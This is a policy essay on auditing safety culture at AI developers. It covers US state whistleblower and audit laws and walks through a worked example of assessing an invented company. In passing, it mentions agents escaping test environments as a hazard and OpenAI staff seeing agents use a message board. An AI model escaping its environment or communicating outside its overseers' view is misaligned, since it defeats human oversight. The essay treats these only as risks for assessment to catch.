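California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. It must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence"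 that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but calls it a step forward for giving employees a secure channel. One clear weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a labeller who works for a supplier isn't the developer's employee.

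The concern must also be about a breach of the law or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 did not understand what it meant, so they would have had little reason to use such a channel.

The law will produce useful evidence about culture, but outsiders will see very little of it. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will combine reports from all the companies and exclude those made only internally. An assessor with internal access could learn much more from the dates of the monthly updates.

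Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it goes significantly further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and mainly check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and published the required documents, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

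The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* touches on culture in one place. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An organisation chart is enough to show that someone has been designated, but to find out whether that person has any power, the auditor would have to ask when they last stopped something and what happened next. The law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need but does not mention interviews with staff, so a cautious auditor might rely on the chart alone.

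Congress could override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law if that law also requires independent audits. In late October 2026 the White House favoured corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

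### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it does not displace the state laws. Its four layers are technical controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole system (Kumari, *US AI accord*).

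The accord covers whether controls work and addresses culture only indirectly. For example, an auditor could confirm that an alarm sounds when it should without asking whether the engineers who hear it feel able to stop a training run. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't prescribe a method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can do this work.

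Embedded evaluators could learn more about culture than annual auditors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work in a company for months can see how people react to unexpected test results, but they may also make friends there and begin to share their assumptions. Replacing the evaluators every year or so would reduce that risk. Their usefulness would depend on which meetings they could attend, whether staff could talk to them privately, and whether they could publish without permission.

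### Proposals for audits and minimum scores

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for outside scrutiny. It proposes that auditors check developers' safety claims and practices using confidential information, including governance records and staff interviews. It describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies because it relies less than the first on what a company says about itself. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this.

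Brundage and colleagues say auditors should examine safety culture in depth from time to time. They class it with governance as a part of a company that changes slowly, whereas software may change every day. Because AI developers' workforces change so quickly, it would be safer to also reassess culture after rapid growth, a new chief executive or a serious incident, just as the paper suggests reviews after new releases and incidents. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might benefit from more auditing, although this doesn't undermine the case for it.

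In an earlier proposal, *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should have to show regulators that their risks are acceptably low before they go ahead. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major global security risk. As part of the evidence, a developer might have to document its safety culture or score highly enough in an independent assessment of it. Their model is the IAEA's reviews of nuclear plants by teams of international experts.

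Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense, but a minimum culture score would be a poor way to do it. Wasil and colleagues don't suggest a minimum, and a regulator would have no basis for choosing one, since nobody has shown that scores predict disasters. A minimum would also encourage developers to manipulate their scores. It would be better to require an assessment with full access, and to penalise developers only for hiding records or ignoring the findings.

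### Scope, contract staff and the assessor

The rest of this section follows an invented developer, Quillmark, through an assessment. Quillmark has 2,000 employees, and another 500 people work for its suppliers on model testing, data labelling, security and data centres. Its board's safety committee commissions the assessment.

The committee and the assessor first agree on three hazards for the assessment to cover: agents escaping from test environments, theft of a model, and the release of a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. These hazards define "safety" in the survey. The assessment covers research and internal use of models as well as public releases, and looks back 12 months. Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, the assessor may extend that period if she finds an earlier warning.

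The assessment includes the 500 contract staff from the start. Quillmark's contracts give it audit rights over its suppliers, so the assessor can contact these workers directly. If she had to ask their managers for names, the managers might choose the most contented workers.

The assessor needs a team, because few people understand both organisational psychology and the training of AI models. She brings in an engineer who has run large training systems and a former aviation investigator. None of them holds shares in Quillmark or its rivals. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a stricter test, which requires an independent outsider to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An assessment firm that earns a third of its income from Quillmark would fail that test even if its staff were scrupulous.

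### The survey and the people who don't answer it

The assessor follows ONR's usual order and starts with a survey. She runs it on her own computers so that Quillmark never holds the raw answers. The survey's statements describe specific situations, such as "If I saw an agent reach a system it should not, I would know whom to tell." Separate statements cover whether staff would feel safe telling that person and whether they would expect action. Contract staff answer a version that distinguishes their employer's managers from Quillmark's.

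Suppose 1,200 of Quillmark's 2,000 employees (60%) answer, and 960 of those (80%) say that they can raise concerns. The 800 who didn't answer might all disagree or all agree, so the true number is somewhere between 960 and 1,760, or 48% to 88% of employees. Quillmark's managers therefore can't conclude that 80% of all staff feel able to speak up.

If a share *r* of staff answer and a share *p* of those agree, the share of all staff who agree is between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The gap between the two limits is the share of staff who didn't answer. This table shows the limits at different response rates when 80% of respondents agree.

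| Share of staff who answer | Lowest possible share who agree | Highest possible share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 94% |
| 60% | 48% | 88% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

The extremes are unlikely, since 800 people seldom all think alike. But frightened or cynical employees may be less likely to answer, so the true figure could easily be well below 80%. If only 40% of those who didn't answer felt able to raise concerns, the figure for the whole company would be 64%. With 80% agreement among those who answered, the assessor would need a response rate of at least 87.5% to be certain that at least 70% of all staff felt able to raise concerns.

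A smaller survey with a higher response rate can be more informative. The assessor could pick 300 employees at random from the payroll and call each one privately for ten minutes, which would take about 50 hours. If 270 took part and 216 of them (again 80%) felt able to raise concerns, the limits would be 72% if none of the other 30 felt able to and 82% if all of them did. Allowing for chance in who was picked widens the range to roughly 67% to 86%, which is still about half as wide as the range from the full survey. However, a call is confidential but not anonymous, so some people will give the answer that feels safest. If answers were much more positive in the calls than in the full survey, that would suggest employees are afraid to speak openly.

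### Small teams and anonymity

The teams that matter most to safety are often small. Quillmark has a team of four who test whether its models could help make biological weapons, and publishing the average of their responses would expose them. The usual solution is to hide the results of any group with fewer than about ten responses.

Hiding a small team's result doesn't always work, because a manager can sometimes calculate it from the results that are shown. Suppose a department has two teams, with ten and four respondents. The department averages 3.8 out of 5 for feeling safe to report, and the larger team averages 4.1. The department's answers add up to 14 × 3.8 = 53.2 and the larger team's to 41, which leaves 12.2 for the other four people. Their manager can then work out that they average 3.05 and feel less safe to report than the larger team. To prevent this, the assessor has to hide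 the larger team's result too.

A minimum group size also fails to keep answers confidential when everyone gives the same one. If all 12 members of a team say they are afraid to report problems, their manager can tell from the result how each of them answered. The assessor can prevent this by writing "most" rather than "100%".

Written comments are riskier still, because a company that builds language models could use a model to compare the style of an anonymous comment with its employees' messages. The assessor should therefore paraphrase comments and keep the originals to herself.

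The four testers still need a way to raise concerns. The assessor interviews all of them and people from several other teams, and reports only problems that come up in more than one team. If she hears about an urgent problem that only one interviewee could know about, she asks that person how to raise it before she tells anyone.

### Interviews and sampled decisions

In the survey, Quillmark's infrastructure engineers report the least confidence that their concerns lead to action. The assessor holds 40 interviews, with extra ones in that department. Ten are with contract workers and five are with people who left in the past year. Quillmark first confirms in writing that these 15 people may speak freely. The assessor asks about events, such as the last time somebody thought a test should stop, rather than opinions.

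She then examines decisions about releases, large training runs, restarts after incidents and changes to safety thresholds. Quillmark gives her a list of 60 from the past year, which she checks against the company's logs in case any are missing. She examines all ten of the riskiest decisions and picks 20 of the other 50 at random, because if managers chose them, they would show her the ones they are proud of.

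A larger sample is more likely to include decisions in which managers ignored a warning. If they did so in five of those 50 decisions, a random sample of 20 has a 93% chance of including at least one such decision, compared with 42% for a random sample of five.

For each decision, she finds out what people knew at the time, who objected, who accepted the risk, and whether managers had agreed beforehand on a result that would stop the work. Quillmark has signed the EU Code, so she also compares the explanation it gave the AI Office with its internal messages. In one case, the explanation describes a unanimous decision, but the messages show that two evaluators asked for another week of testing and got no reply. She learns more from this about how Quillmark handles disagreement than she would from a high score for challenge.

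### Tracing concerns to an outcome

Mondaq's *The Signals of a Healthy Speak Up Culture* recommends tracking how long companies take to close cases, how often investigators confirm a report, and what happens as a result. These figures are useful, but they only cover concerns that reached the official log, so the assessor starts with concerns people mentioned in interviews and then checks whether they appear in the log.

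| What happened to the concern | Number |
|---|---|
| Somebody told a manager or colleague about it | 40 |
| Somebody entered it in the log | 22 |
| A person with the authority to act made a decision | 18 |
| The person who raised it received an answer with reasons | 9 |

From its log, Quillmark would calculate that it decided 82% of concerns (18 of 22), but it decided only 45% of all 40. Most of the 18 unlogged concerns never got past a line manager, so a faster investigations team would not help much. Quillmark could instead require managers to log anything that involves one of the three hazards. The 40 concerns aren't a random sample, since people remember the ones that annoyed them, but each unlogged concern is a real case that the company can look into.

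She also checks what happened to the people who raised concerns. If several of them later received worse appraisals, she reads the appraisals and asks their managers why, because she can't prove retaliation from averages over so few people.

For incidents that affected outsiders, the assessor compares Quillmark's dates with the legal deadlines. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware that its model was involved. Illinois will allow 72 hours for critical incidents, and California allows 15 days. These periods start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that investigates slowly can meet every deadline. She therefore also records when an employee or alarm first detected something wrong.

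### Feedback and repetition

Quillmark's managers see the draft report but may correct only factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The assessor gives the board committee a list of every correction they request, so the committee would see if they had asked her to soften "ignored" to "deprioritised".

Within a month, she presents the main findings to employees and contract staff. The managers then say what they will change, by when and who is responsible, and which suggestions they have rejected and why. Staff who hear nothing back are less likely to answer the next survey. The two evaluators who asked for another week of testing should also get a reply, even if it is nearly a year late.

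Six months later, the assessor checks whether the changes have happened by tracing a few new concerns. Quillmark repeats a short survey with the same core statements every year. It repeats the full assessment every two years, or sooner after a serious incident, a merger or a 50% increase in staff. These intervals are guesses, because nobody has studied how fast culture changes at AI developers. Monthly surveys would be a mistake, because staff would tire of them before managers had time to fix anything.

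### Trade secrets

A culture assessor needs less confidential information than an auditor who tests models. The assessor needs to know, for example, that a manager approved a model two days after it failed a test, but rarely how the company trained it. When the assessor does need technical details, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them to a few members of the assessment team on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise material too sensitive to share. A summary by the developer's own model would be weak evidence, because the developer could influence what the model leaves out.

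Illinois will let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying to protect secrets. Such restrictions are reasonable for a document about model design, but an interview would not be confidential if the company could inspect the notes. The assessment contract should therefore make interview notes the assessor's property and deny the company access to them.

Developers in both states must describe what kind of information they have removed from a published document and explain why. Quillmark's contract also requires a retired judge to decide any case in which the assessor thinks a deletion hides misconduct rather than a secret.

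### Who pays the assessor?

Quillmark pays for its assessment, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The Illinois law bars developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year may still soften her report. A non-renewable contract for a fixed number of years would reduce this temptation.

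Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, as well as cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and an official body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. That body would be one answer to Desai's question.

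A common fund would be better still, with each developer paying in according to its size and an independent board choosing the assessors. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its law, so such a levy is practical. Contributions would have to be compulsory, unlike the fees that supported Britain's banking culture board.

### Should companies publish the results?

Publication would add the outside pressure that the confidential British bank surveys mostly lacked, and let other developers learn from a company's mistakes. But it would also give managers, and employees who own shares, a reason to inflate the survey scores.

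The best compromise is to publish the parts that are hard to fake and keep private the parts that depend on candour. Quillmark would publish the scope, the methods, the assessor's fee, the response rate and the assessor's findings about how the company handled decisions and concerns. Team scores and interview notes would stay confidential. The board would receive the full report, and employees would receive the company-wide survey results. Because those results would probably leak, Quillmark should state the range of 48% to 88% alongside the 80% before somebody else quotes the 80% alone.

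In Illinois, developers must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Culture assessments could follow the same timetable. In each new report, the assessor should also list the problems from the previous one and say which of them the company has fixed. Readers could then see whether Quillmark fixes the problems that assessors find, without having to trust a score.
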